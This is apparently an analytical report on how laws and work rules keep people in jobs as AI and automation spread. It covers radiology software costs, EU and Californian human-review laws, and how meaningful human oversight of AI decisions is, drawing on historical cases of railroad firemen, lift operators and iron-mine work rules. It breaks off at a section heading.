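A radiologist who earns $571,000 for 1,800 hours of work costs about $317 an hour, so software would save only about $16 on a three-minute mammogram reading. One additional $1 million malpractice claim for every 63,000 mammograms would cancel that saving. In ScreenTrustCAD, the software found four fewer cancers than two radiologists did, or about one fewer for every 14,000 women. That difference may be due to chance, and most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, which is an easier standard to match. But if the difference were real, software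 would save money only if fewer than about one in four or five of the extra missed cancers led to a $1 million claim.

If hospitals did go ahead, the rules would have protected a lot of reading but few jobs. American clinics take about 40 million mammograms a year. If 30 million are for screening and software cleared 60% of them, radiologists would have 18 million fewer to read. At three minutes each, that would save 900,000 hours, or the work of 500 radiologists reading full time. This is just over 1% of the country's radiologists and about a third of the number of jobs that had been open for more than 60 days in May 2026.

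Most of the radiologists affected could therefore find other work, though someone who had read only mammograms for years might need retraining. MedScout found that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to handle more scans, not to replace the people who read them. For now, removing the rules would mostly change what breast radiologists do, but it would threaten their jobs more if software also took over other common scans.

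### If the rules on complex scans disappeared

A CT scan of a patient with unexplained abdominal pain, by contrast, requires the reader to examine many organs, compare the images with earlier scans and decide which findings matter for this patient. Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that AI does not yet have the judgement for this. His company sells tools to radiologists, so it benefits if they stay, but AI does run into practical difficulties. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, because both look bright on the image.

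Complex scans also lack the kind of trial evidence that supports software in breast screening. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan, the reading costs about $53, and one extra $1 million claim per 19,000 scans would cancel the saving from using software instead. A test on a few thousand patients can't rule out an error that rare. Seth adds that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs, which limits how much a hospital could gain by taking the risk.

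Most hospitals would therefore probably keep a doctor on complex scans even if no rule required it. The rules account for few of these jobs today, though they will account for more if software becomes reliable enough to work without a doctor.

Software that drafts reports could reduce the work sooner. If it let two radiologists do the work of three, demand growing at Britain's recent rate for complex imaging would take about seven years to fully occupy the existing radiologists again, even if hospitals hired no more.

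## Laws that require a person to decide

Most of the rules that keep radiologists reading scans are older than the software that might replace radiologists. Legislators have since begun to write laws with such software in mind, requiring a person to take part in decisions about loans, dismissals, patients and pupils. Some give anyone affected by an automated decision the right to have a person review it. Others require companies to have someone oversee the system, or reserve certain jobs, such as teaching, for people.

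| Legal form | Example | What the person must do | How many people it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to human review | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | Reconsider an automated decision | Depends on how many people ask and how long a review takes |
| Duty to oversee | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | No number, with one exception |
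| Post reserved for a human | California's AB 2148, on public schools | Hold the job | No number |

Unlike train-crew laws, most laws that require a person to decide do not set a number of workers, so the number of jobs they keep depends on how long a person spends on each decision.

### Europe's right to human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must provide a human reviewer to anyone who asks and let them contest the result.

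These exceptions greatly affect how many reviewers a company needs. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and a person must be involved in every decision, it needs enough staff to review them all. If an exception applies and 3% of applicants ask for a review, it needs enough staff for 60 reviews a day.

OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains how European courts have partly closed what seems an even easier loophole in the word "solely", which is that a company could have an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about a bank loan, the EU's Court of Justice held that the real decision came when software generated the applicant's credit score, before bank staff considered the loan. A decision can therefore count as automated even if a person takes part, provided that person has no real influence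 on the outcome. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

An employer that rubber-stamps an algorithm's ranking of candidates for promotion may be breaking the law for the same reason. But a company can meet the courts' standard by giving a few reviewers the authority and information to change decisions, so it can employ fewer people than it did before it bought the software.

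### The AI Act's duty to oversee

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a person needs less contact with individual cases. Makers of high-risk systems, which include most AI that carries out an employer's functions, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the output too readily.

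A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, but it doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, Article 14 works much like a minimum crew rule. It requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

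According to OnLabor, it is not yet clear how companies should meet the general requirement. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, argues that an auditor cannot determine whether a company has complied, because the technical standards for judging this do not exist. Kandasamy adds that a firm can meet every requirement of the act while cutting thousands of jobs. This is unsurprising because the act is modelled on product safety rules, which concern what a system does to the people it affects, not how many people the company employs.

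Under the act's original timetable, these duties would have applied to employers' systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and in mid-November 2026 OnLabor described the act as not yet fully applicable.

### Firing and discipline in California

California's SB 947, one of several laws on AI at work that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies mainly on the system must have a person corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate or misleading.

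The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person reviewed the decision. It must name someone the worker can contact and, on request, describe the worker's data.

The reviewer may corroborate the software's recommendation with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but the law's weak point is that the reviewer may also use the same data the software used. Suppose warehouse software recommends firing a packer because a faulty scanner wrongly recorded long breaks. A reviewer who rereads the scanner's log will find the same breaks and confirm the recommendation. Checking how many boxes the packer filled might reveal the fault, but the law lets the employer choose the evidence.

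The penalty is $500 per violation, which would pay for ten hours of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. If the state caught one violation in 20, the expected penalty would be $25, or half an hour of review. Lawsuits may matter more, because the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek punitive damages. Once they show that an employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely mainly on the software.

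The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and the Teamsters sponsored the bill. Hospitals opposed it through a coalition, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026). In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring and promotion, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. In July the new bill still required an "independent investigation" of the basis for a decision, the California Hospital Association noted, but the final version Newsom signed requires only a human reviewer.

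A union can waive the law in a collective agreement, which gives it something to trade in negotiations. The waiver must be explicit, and the agreement must contain its own protection from algorithmic management.

SB 947 still allows an employer to abolish a job because software can do it. Kobie (2026) observes in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* that Californians can still lose their jobs to AI, but a human has to decide to fire them. Another new law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. These disclosures may eventually provide useful data on how often this happens.

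### Who decides in a Californian hospital

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, which the labour federation describes as requiring licensed professionals, not AI, to remain the decision-makers in clinical practice. An earlier version of the bill, from April, came close to that. It barred any clinical decision based solely on AI output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement before approving a decision based on that output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

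The law Newsom signed is weaker. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). A doctor who approves 200 recommendations in a row without reading them still has that ability, so the hospital could argue that it took reasonable steps.

Hospitals opposed the bill's earlier wording. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) urged the Assembly on their behalf in May to vote no, arguing that AI improves early detection and reduces burnout. The California Hospital Association became neutral after legislators amended the bill.

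AB 1979 prohibits hospitals from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, and from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The ban on directing staff could protect nurses, because a hospital might otherwise use software to guide a lower-paid assistant through a nurse's assessment. Licensing law already reserved these functions, so AB 1979 mainly clarifies that software cannot stand in for the licence holder. Hospitals may still use AI to write notes, send reminders and help patients find information.

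A similar new law prohibits lawyers from fully handing over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A lawyer who makes even a short edit to an AI-written draft would presumably comply.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). The bill was apparently AB 2575, which National Nurses United says affirmed health workers' right to override AI without fear of retaliation. A right to exercise judgement is less useful to nurses if their managers can punish them for using it. Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

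### Human teachers and professors

California's education laws, which Newsom signed earlier in the year, are shorter and more absolute. AB 2148, signed on 30 June, defines public school employees and contractors working in schools as natural persons. It covers teachers, principals, counsellors, nurses and psychologists, among others. SB 928, signed on 27 August, requires the faculty of California State University and the official instructor of each course to be people who meet the university's qualifications.

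Hardly anyone opposed either law. Both houses passed AB 2148 with no votes against, according to CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026). The original bill would also have protected school and university staff who refused to use educational technology, and barred employers from disciplining them based on AI output. Legislators removed these parts because of concerns about how they would work, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026).

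The university took no position on SB 928, and no opponents registered with the legislature. The bill's sponsors, the labour federation and the California Faculty Association, called it "essential to protect jobs" and to preserve the human element in teaching, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026). The faculty union has given at least $3.4 million to state candidates since 2020.

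The law may have met no opposition because it restricts the university so little. SB 928 expressly allows employees to use AI in providing services to students and sets no limit on how many students one instructor may have. A lecturer who now teaches four classes of 30 has 120 students. If AI gave the lessons and marked the work while each lecturer supervised 1,200 students, the university could cut nine of every ten lecturers and still have a human instructor for every course. Limits on such cuts would have to come from the union's contract or the university's own rules.

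The university probably wouldn't replace many lecturers today even without the law. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of attempts to do so. The university has committed $13 million a year to ChatGPT until 2029, but it bought the service for students and staff to use. In at least one dispute, the faculty union filed charges with the state labour board over what it said were efforts at the Sacramento campus to replace some of its members' work with bots, according to Local News Matters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026).

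### From 10 cases a day to 200

Suppose a lender uses software to decide 2,000 loan applications a day, and the law requires a person to review each one. Reviewers work eight hours a day, 250 days a year. At first each reviewer reads the whole file and handles 10 cases a day. Later the lender gives them a one-page summary of each file and a button, and each reviewer handles 200 a day.

Assume also that the software gets 2% of applications wrong, or 40 a day, and that careful reviewers catch three-quarters of these mistakes while hurried ones catch a quarter.

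| | 10 cases a day | 200 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 48 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Reviewers needed | 200 | 10 |
| Mistakes caught, out of 40 a day | 30 | 10 |
| Mistakes each reviewer approves in a year | 12 or 13 | 750 |

The lender has cut 95% of the reviewers' jobs, although a person still decides every case. Even the European courts might accept the faster review, because the reviewers change ten decisions a day and so have some influence on outcomes.

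Whether the slower review is better for society depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, the extra 190 reviewer-days cost $76,000 and catch 20 more mistakes, or $3,800 per mistake. That is worth paying if a wrong decision means an applicant loses a house, but not if the applicant can get the same loan from another lender nearby. The lender will choose the faster review in both cases unless it has to pay for the harm.

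A law that gives customers a right to speak to a person can preserve more work than a law that requires a person to review decisions, because an employer can't hurry customers as easily as reviewers. According to the Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*, the state's AB 1609 requires large businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request during business hours, and the union that sponsored it expects it to protect its members' jobs.

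The law protects call agents' jobs only while customers want to speak to a person. If a company received 10,000 calls a day and one caller in five asked for a person, ten-minute conversations would occupy about 42 agents full time. It would need some more to keep the wait under 15 minutes at busy times. If the software improved until only one caller in 20 asked for a person, about 10 agents could do the work.

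California has also tried paying employers to keep people. A new tax credit gives local news outlets $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that, Merchant reports. An outlet that pays a reporter $60,000 saves only $40,000 by replacing one of those five with software. Unlike a duty to review, the credit protects jobs just as well when the work gets faster, but taxpayers have to fund it.

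### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People often miss errors when a machine is usually right. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the computer did worse, because they missed events it failed to point out and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Mammogram readers behaved similarly when early detection software failed to mark a cancer.

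Reviewers can do better when they have their own information. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied American child welfare staff who used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the system had shown some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the details of each report and had done the job before the software was introduced.

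These staff had made thousands of decisions without software, so they knew what a wrong one looked like. Many future reviewers will only ever have approved a machine's recommendations, and they may not be able to spot a bad one. A lender that moved to 200 cases a day would have experienced reviewers at first, but the quality of its reviews could fall as they retired.

The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green thinks such policies can do harm because they make it easier to justify using a flawed system. He would require public agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they use an algorithm. That seems fair, though agencies rarely had to show similar evidence for the officials who used to decide without algorithms.

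### The value of a name on the decision

A reviewer who seldom overrules the software may still be worth having. A worker who has lost a job can call the person named in the dismissal notice and explain, for example, that a scanner was broken. The employer may choose its software more carefully if one of its managers has to defend the results. Some people also think that nobody should lose a livelihood without a person taking responsibility for it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

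These are good arguments for having a person people can reach who has the power to change the decision. Under these arguments, that person doesn't have to look at every case, so they justify fewer jobs than the argument from accuracy does.

The wrong person can also be held accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The hurried loan reviewer, who has barely two minutes for each decision and approves about 750 wrong ones a year, is in that position. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version of AB 2575 would have stopped companies that developed or used AI from defending themselves by blaming a health worker for failing to override it.

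Making reviewers personally liable for their decisions could limit their caseloads even if the law sets no maximum. It may do so for doctors whose names appear on prescriptions that software renews. But an employer removes most of this pressure if it insures its reviewers against claims.

### Making the review count

A law could set a minimum time for each review. Ten minutes per case would limit a reviewer to 48 cases a day, so the lender would need 42 reviewers instead of 10. Software can record how long a file stays open, but not whether anyone is reading it. The minimum would also be the same for an obvious approval as for a difficult refusal.

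Regulators could instead test the reviewers. If the software makes mistakes in 2% of cases and a careful reviewer catches three-quarters of them, that reviewer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of approving 1,000 cases in a row. A run like that would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But if the software is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, even a careful reviewer would approve 1,000 in a row nearly half the time. The employer would then have to plant mistakes among the real cases and count how many the reviewer found. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

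The EU has adopted a vaguer rule for people who work through apps such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated decisions effectively. These people must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so, a protection much like the one Newsom refused to California's nurses. How many jobs the directive creates will depend on how courts interpret "sufficient" staffing.

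A caseload limit is the easiest remedy to enforce, because an inspector only has to divide cases by reviewers. India already limits how many large companies one auditor may sign for, but SB 947 and AB 1979 set no such cap. With a limit of 40 cases a day per reviewer, the lender would need 50 reviewers, even if the software improved until it made only two mistakes a day.

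## How such protections end

California's laws on human review are too new to show how such protections end, but the protections for two older jobs have already ended. American railroads employed firemen for decades on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend, and building owners employed lift operators long after passengers could press the buttons themselves.

### Firemen without a fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the boiler while the engineer drove. Diesels made the fireman's work unnecessary. *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees* (Agnew, 1952) dates the diesels' arrival to 1924 in rail yards, 1934 on passenger trains and 1941 on freight trains.

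The firemen's union won its crew rule when diesels were still rare and the rule cost the railroads almost nothing. The National Diesel Agreement of February 1937 put a fireman on nearly every diesel except light yard engines. The largest railroads then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to figures the railroads gave for Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985). Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels.

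The rule didn't stop railroads from buying diesels, because much of the saving came from fuel and maintenance. In March 1949, fuel for an hour of yard work cost $0.69 with a diesel and $2.41 with a coal-burning engine. A crew rule blocks a machine only if the machine must replace the crew to pay for itself. As late as 1952, Agnew found no noteworthy loss of firemen's jobs.

By the late 1950s nearly every locomotive was a diesel, and the railroads were under pressure from other forms of transport, as the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967) recounts. The railroads asked to drop firemen from freight and yard service in 1956, shelved the request for three years, and renewed it in November 1959. A presidential commission sided with the railroads in February 1962, but the unions rejected its report.

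Under the Railway Labor Act, neither the railroads nor the unions could change the contract until negotiation and mediation had failed. The president could then delay a strike further by appointing an emergency board to investigate. By the summer of 1963, the two sides had gone through all these steps without reaching agreement. To prevent a national rail strike, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration on 28 August. Time called it the first arbitration Congress had ever imposed in peacetime.

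### What the arbitrators decided

On 26 November 1963, the arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen did no useful work, but found that other crew members could usually do their work. On a freight train, for example, a brakeman normally rode in the cab and could watch the track. Railroads could therefore cut firemen's jobs, although the union could keep firemen on 10% of the freight and yard crews in each district.

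What happened to each fireman depended mainly on length of service:

| Length of service | Terms of the 1963 award |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | Immediate dismissal with severance pay |
| 2 to 10 years | Could stay until the railroad offered a comparable job, with earnings guaranteed for five years after the move |
| More than 10 years | Could continue to work as a fireman |

Firemen who had worked little in recent years got weaker protection.

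Lawsuits delayed the cuts until the spring of 1964. By 31 March 1966, when the award expired, railroads had eliminated about 18,000 firemen's jobs, or 60% of those it covered, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970). The railroads made these cuts quickly and on locomotives they already owned, which is strong evidence that the rule had been keeping most of these firemen in work. But the award's expiry date also gave railroads a reason to hurry, so some of the jobs might have lasted longer under a permanent repeal.

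When the award expired, the union struck 12 railroads to get the jobs back. The courts let the cuts stand but barred the railroads from making more under the award. About 20,000 firemen remained in 1970, including those on passenger trains. The railroads estimated that restoring the lost jobs would cost $233 million a year and bring their total spending on firemen to about two-thirds of their 1969 net operating income.

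Mediators nearly settled the dispute in 1970 with a new job that combined the work of firemen and brakemen, but the talks broke down over the use of portable radios. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed to train firemen as future engineers. This gave the railroads a use for them, and the union thought the issue was settled for good.

The railroads reopened the dispute over firemen in the 1980s. In September 1985, Emergency Board No. 208 concluded that railroads should eliminate the remaining firemen's jobs through attrition, 22 years after arbitrators had found most firemen unnecessary. About 5,000 of the jobs were left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. A national agreement followed on 31 October. A contract clause in Law Insider's *Fireman Seniority Sample Clauses* still uses the title, giving trainee engineers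 a seniority date "as a fireman".

### State laws that outlived the contract

State law also protected some firemen. A 1907 Arkansas law required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on many freight trains with more than 25 cars. In 1958, Arkansas voters decisively refused to repeal the state's crew laws.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Congress had not meant its arbitration law to override state laws setting minimum train crews. A lower court then struck down the Arkansas laws, finding that they had no substantial effect on safety. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, holding that legislators should decide how much to pay for extra safety. It noted that railroad accidents had increased between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking. The lower court had pointed out that the increase began before the cuts.

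The Supreme Court said that Congress could set crew sizes nationally. A higher level of government can therefore end local protections all at once, but only if it clearly says so. New York moved more slowly, repealing two of its three crew laws in 1966 but keeping the one that required a fireman. Some states still required firemen on passenger trains in 1985.

### Lift operators

Lifts that passengers could run themselves appeared in private houses and small apartment buildings in the 1890s. Lifts in tall buildings were harder to automate because several fast cars had to share the traffic. Engineers at the lift maker Otis applied for patents in 1925 on a system that needed no operator, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. The system could send one car to each call and bring more cars into service at busy times, but passengers still had to open the doors by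 hand.

Automatic doors arrived in 1948. In 1950, a Dallas office building installed what the engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, describes as the first operatorless lift, so 1950 is a reasonable date for when the technology became workable in large buildings.

Lift operators had kept their jobs partly because older lifts needed them and partly because passengers felt safer with them. The historian Lee Gray, quoted by Gizmodo, said some people walked into a driverless lift, looked around and walked straight out. A strike by New York's operators in 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and gave building owners a reason to want lifts that worked without operators. But the strike did not end the job quickly, as the city still had 35,000 operators five years later.

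By November 1963 only 10,000 lift operators were left, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. That was about $31,000 per job cut. Management expected to recover the money within five years, which implies that each operator cost about $6,000 a year. An owner whose old lifts still worked well might reasonably have waited to replace them.

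Cameras took over some of the lift operators' work. In one building, the doorman watched the lifts on a screen and threw out a man he didn't recognise. But some passengers remained nervous, and some young women would not board an empty lift.

A few New York buildings kept their elevator operators. According to Design Observer, some pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for them because residents value the security and service. These jobs don't need a rule to protect them, since residents are willing to pay.

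The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 census that automation had since eliminated, as Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports.

### How long the jobs lasted

| Job | Workable technology | End of the job | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen in rail yards | 1924 | 1985 agreement, then attrition | At least 61 |
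| Firemen on freight trains | 1941 | 1985 agreement, then attrition | At least 44 |
| Lift operators in New York | 1950 | About 1973, by their union leader's forecast | About 23 |

It is uncertain when the job of lift operator ended in New York. In 1963 Thomas Shortman, the union leader, expected it to disappear from the city within a decade. If the number of operators had kept falling at its average pace since 1950, about 3,800 would have remained in 1973.

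The crew rule cannot explain all of the difference between the two jobs, because jobs can also last a long time without one. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), telephone operators kept their jobs for decades after automatic switching arrived. But without the rule, firemen might have lost their jobs faster than lift operators did, because a railroad with diesels had already paid for the machine, while a building owner had to buy new lifts before dismissing anyone.

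The jobs also disappeared at different speeds. The number of lift operators fell as owners replaced equipment one building at a time. Firemen's jobs lasted until the arbitrators lifted the rule, and most of the jobs it covered were gone within two years. A rule that holds back automation for a long time can make the eventual losses more sudden, unless the settlement that ends it spreads them out.

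### Attrition among New York's conductors

Railway News' *NY Governor Vetoes Subway Crew Bill* (2025) puts the number of New York subway conductors at roughly 3,600. Suppose the union agreed to let the transit authority leave their posts empty as they retired or left. If a share *a* left each year, the number remaining after *t* years would be:

3,600 × (1 − a)^t

| Share leaving each year | Years until half the posts are gone | Posts left after 10 years | Posts left after 20 years |
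|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.0 | about 2,390 | about 1,590 |
| 7% | 9.6 | about 1,740 | about 840 |
| 12% | 5.4 | about 1,000 | about 280 |

If 7% of the remaining conductors left each year, about 250 would leave in the first year but only about 130 in the tenth. Eliminating nine in ten posts would take almost 32 years. Over the first ten years, the authority would save only about 29% of the wages it would have saved by cutting every conductor at once.

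In practice, the share of conductors leaving each year would vary. Many might retire within a few years of one another, after which a younger group could stay for decades. A guarantee of lifetime work might also persuade people not to quit. Transfers to other jobs would make the posts disappear faster. If 7% of conductors left each year and another 3% became operators, half the conductors' posts would be gone in under seven years.

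The number of firemen fell by an average of 8.8% a year, from about 20,000 in 1970 to 5,000 in 1985. This is only a rough measure of attrition, because railroads were also training new engineers under the fireman's title. At that rate, the cuts of 1964 to 1966 would have taken about ten years, so most of them must have come through dismissals, severance pay and transfers. Accounts that attribute the end of the firemen's jobs to attrition therefore describe the later years better than the first big cut.

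### Quicker ways out

An employer that doesn't want to wait for people to retire can pay them to leave. As with the dockworkers' buyouts, the price depends on how long the workers could otherwise keep their jobs. The presidential commission of 1962 proposed that a fireman with five years' service should get 60% of past pay for 36 months, or 1.8 years' pay. Since the railroads already owned the diesels, the saved wages would have covered that cost in less than two years. One railroad agreed to pay the telegraph operators it dismissed 60% of their annual earnings for up to five years, according to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*.

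A waiver lets one employer stop following a rule that still applies to others. American railroads have used waivers to test automated track inspection and reduce inspections by people (Stephens, 2024, *Rail labor seeks regulations to protect workers from technological advancements*). Although waivers are supposed to be exceptions, one that the Long Island Rail Road received in 1975 was still in force in 2024. The Biden administration repeatedly denied or ignored waiver requests that unions opposed. By June 2026, the freight railroad CSX was planning fewer human inspections under a new waiver, according to *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a partisan account from the World Socialist Web Site.

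The railroads say they want inspectors to fix defects instead of looking for them. Redefining a job can be an alternative to cutting it, as when firemen became trainee engineers. It can also lead to a smaller workforce, because a railroad may need fewer people to repair track than to inspect and repair it.

Unions don't always agree to move their members into new jobs. In 2023 Norfolk Southern and the conductors' union ended talks about moving conductors from trains to jobs on the ground. A day later, Union Pacific announced a deal that kept two-person crews on much of its network, according to *UP, union reach agreement to maintain two-person crews on much of railroad* (2023).

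### Repealing the certificate for signal workers

Signal workers install, test and repair the equipment that tells trains when to stop. A federal rule of May 2024 required railroads to train these workers, check their skills and safety records, and certify them before they did this work. Railroads also had to be able to revoke a worker's certificate. The certificate was close to an occupational licence, except that the railroad issued it. The rule set no minimum number of workers.

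Within two months, the railroads' trade bodies asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to reconsider the rule. Among other objections, short lines said that dozens of railroads might each have to certify and test the same contractor. In March 2025 FRA announced it would not enforce the deadlines, and the protection largely stopped working in practice. On 15 May 2026 FRA (2026) proposed to repeal the whole rule, and said that in the meantime it would neither review railroads' certification programmes nor enforce the deadlines.

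FRA's reason is that the rule would cost $9.4 million over ten years and bring $2.9 million in benefits. The benefit estimate excludes several effects that the agency had not given a dollar value, such as damage to other people's property and the cost of cleaning up after accidents. The agency asked the public for information about these effects and later extended the comment period by 30 days, to mid-August.

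ASLRRA, the short lines' trade body, and allied rail associations told FRA that they back full repeal (ASLRRA, 2026). The transport unions reply in TTD's *FRA Should Reverse Efforts to Gut Certification Standards* (2026) that signal workers do safety-critical work and that the rule followed years of review. Some legislators have also asked FRA to keep the rule, according to Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*.

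Repealing the rule would probably eliminate few jobs. The rule costs about $1.3 million a year, enough to pay only 13 workers $100,000 each, and railroads would still need people to maintain their signals. The bigger risk is that some of them would be less well trained.

FRA estimated this rule's net cost at $6.5 million over ten years, almost the same as its estimate for the two-person crew rule, which it defended in court. Cost alone therefore does not explain why FRA chose this rule to repeal. The crew rule has strong union support and is easy to explain to the public, which may have mattered more.

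The wording of the law also made the signal rule easier to repeal. Congress said the government "may" require certificates for signal workers, so the Federal Railroad Administration can withdraw the requirement on its own. Congress made certification compulsory for engineers and conductors, so only Congress can remove that requirement.

### What speeds or slows the end

Competition from firms not bound by a crew rule puts pressure on both employers and unions, and may divide workers in the same union. In 1985 Emergency Board No. 208 warned that trucks were steadily taking the railroads' business, and that keeping firemen would endanger other well-paid railroad jobs. The union's other members had already accepted the national deal that the firemen rejected.

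Public ownership often weakens the pressure to end these protections. The New York subway has no rival subway to undercut it, and its managers answer to politicians who want to keep conductors. But public owners can end protections quickly. Conrail, a freight railroad that the US government still mostly owned, agreed in June 1985 to eliminate firemen's jobs through attrition, months before the national settlement.

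Employers push harder for smaller crews when they are short of money. In 1972, the bankrupt Penn Central railroad was in dispute with its union over the number of brakemen (*In Re Penn Central Transportation Company*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1972). However, a bankrupt employer may be unable to afford generous buyouts in return for the job cuts it wants.

Accidents tend to prolong crew rules or create new ones, as the Lac-Mégantic disaster did, even when nobody can show that a larger crew would have helped.

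A labour shortage can make protected jobs easier to cut when displaced workers can fill vacancies nearby, but it can also help preserve those jobs. In 1970 the firemen's union argued that eliminating firemen had left too few people to promote to engineer. In response, the 1972 agreement made firemen the railroads' trainee engineers, which helped the job last another 13 years.

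## What these rules cost, what they protect and how much work they cover

Competition from trucks helped to end the railway fireman's job, but it took decades. The Great Lakes iron mines faced a new competitor within a few years, and their response gives one of the clearest measurements of what work rules can cost.

### Work rules in the iron mines

For nearly a century, steelmakers around Chicago bought their ore from mines in Minnesota, Michigan and Canada, because shipping it from further away cost too much. Then steel production slumped in the early 1980s, ore prices in Europe fell, and Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for less than the local price. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that the local mines then doubled their output per hour of work in a few years, after little change in the previous decade.

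Union rules at the mines had kept repair work separate from production work. A machine operator could not change a fuse or a wiper blade and had to call the repair staff, who were divided into nearly 30 job classifications. A welder might wait for a pipefitter to finish something the welder could easily have done. Rules like these can cost more than a fireman on a diesel train did. The fireman added a wage to the cost of each train, but the mines' rules also left expensive machines idle.

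Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it could cut two repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work there fell from 50–55% of all hours to about 28%, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level. For every 100 jobs before the crisis, about 53 were in repairs. Afterwards 50 jobs remained, about 14 of them in repairs, so repair workers accounted for almost four in five of the jobs lost.

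Schmitz found that the other likely explanations (the closure of the worst mines, changes in scale, new technology and better-trained workers) each explained little of the gain. One Minnesota mine closed in 1986 and reopened without a union in 1990. Within a few years its productivity was four times its 1980 level, compared with at most three times at the mines that stayed unionised.

The Robe River mine in Australia is a useful case because it was not in crisis when new owners replaced the senior managers and scrapped the old work rules in July 1986. Over the next five years, output rose by about 75% and output per worker tripled, so the mine needed roughly 40% less labour overall.

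This is strong evidence that work rules mattered, but weaker evidence about which ones did. The American mines also introduced profit sharing and joint committees, and many frightened miners dropped old habits without waiting for a new contract. The new managers at Robe River may have improved other things too.

Minntac's rules seem to have kept up to half of its workers in their jobs, but only while Brazilian ore was too expensive to ship to Chicago. By the time the rules changed, owners had mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and were considering closing the others for good. By then the same rules may have been reducing employment by making mines more likely to close.

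### Petrol pumps and nurses

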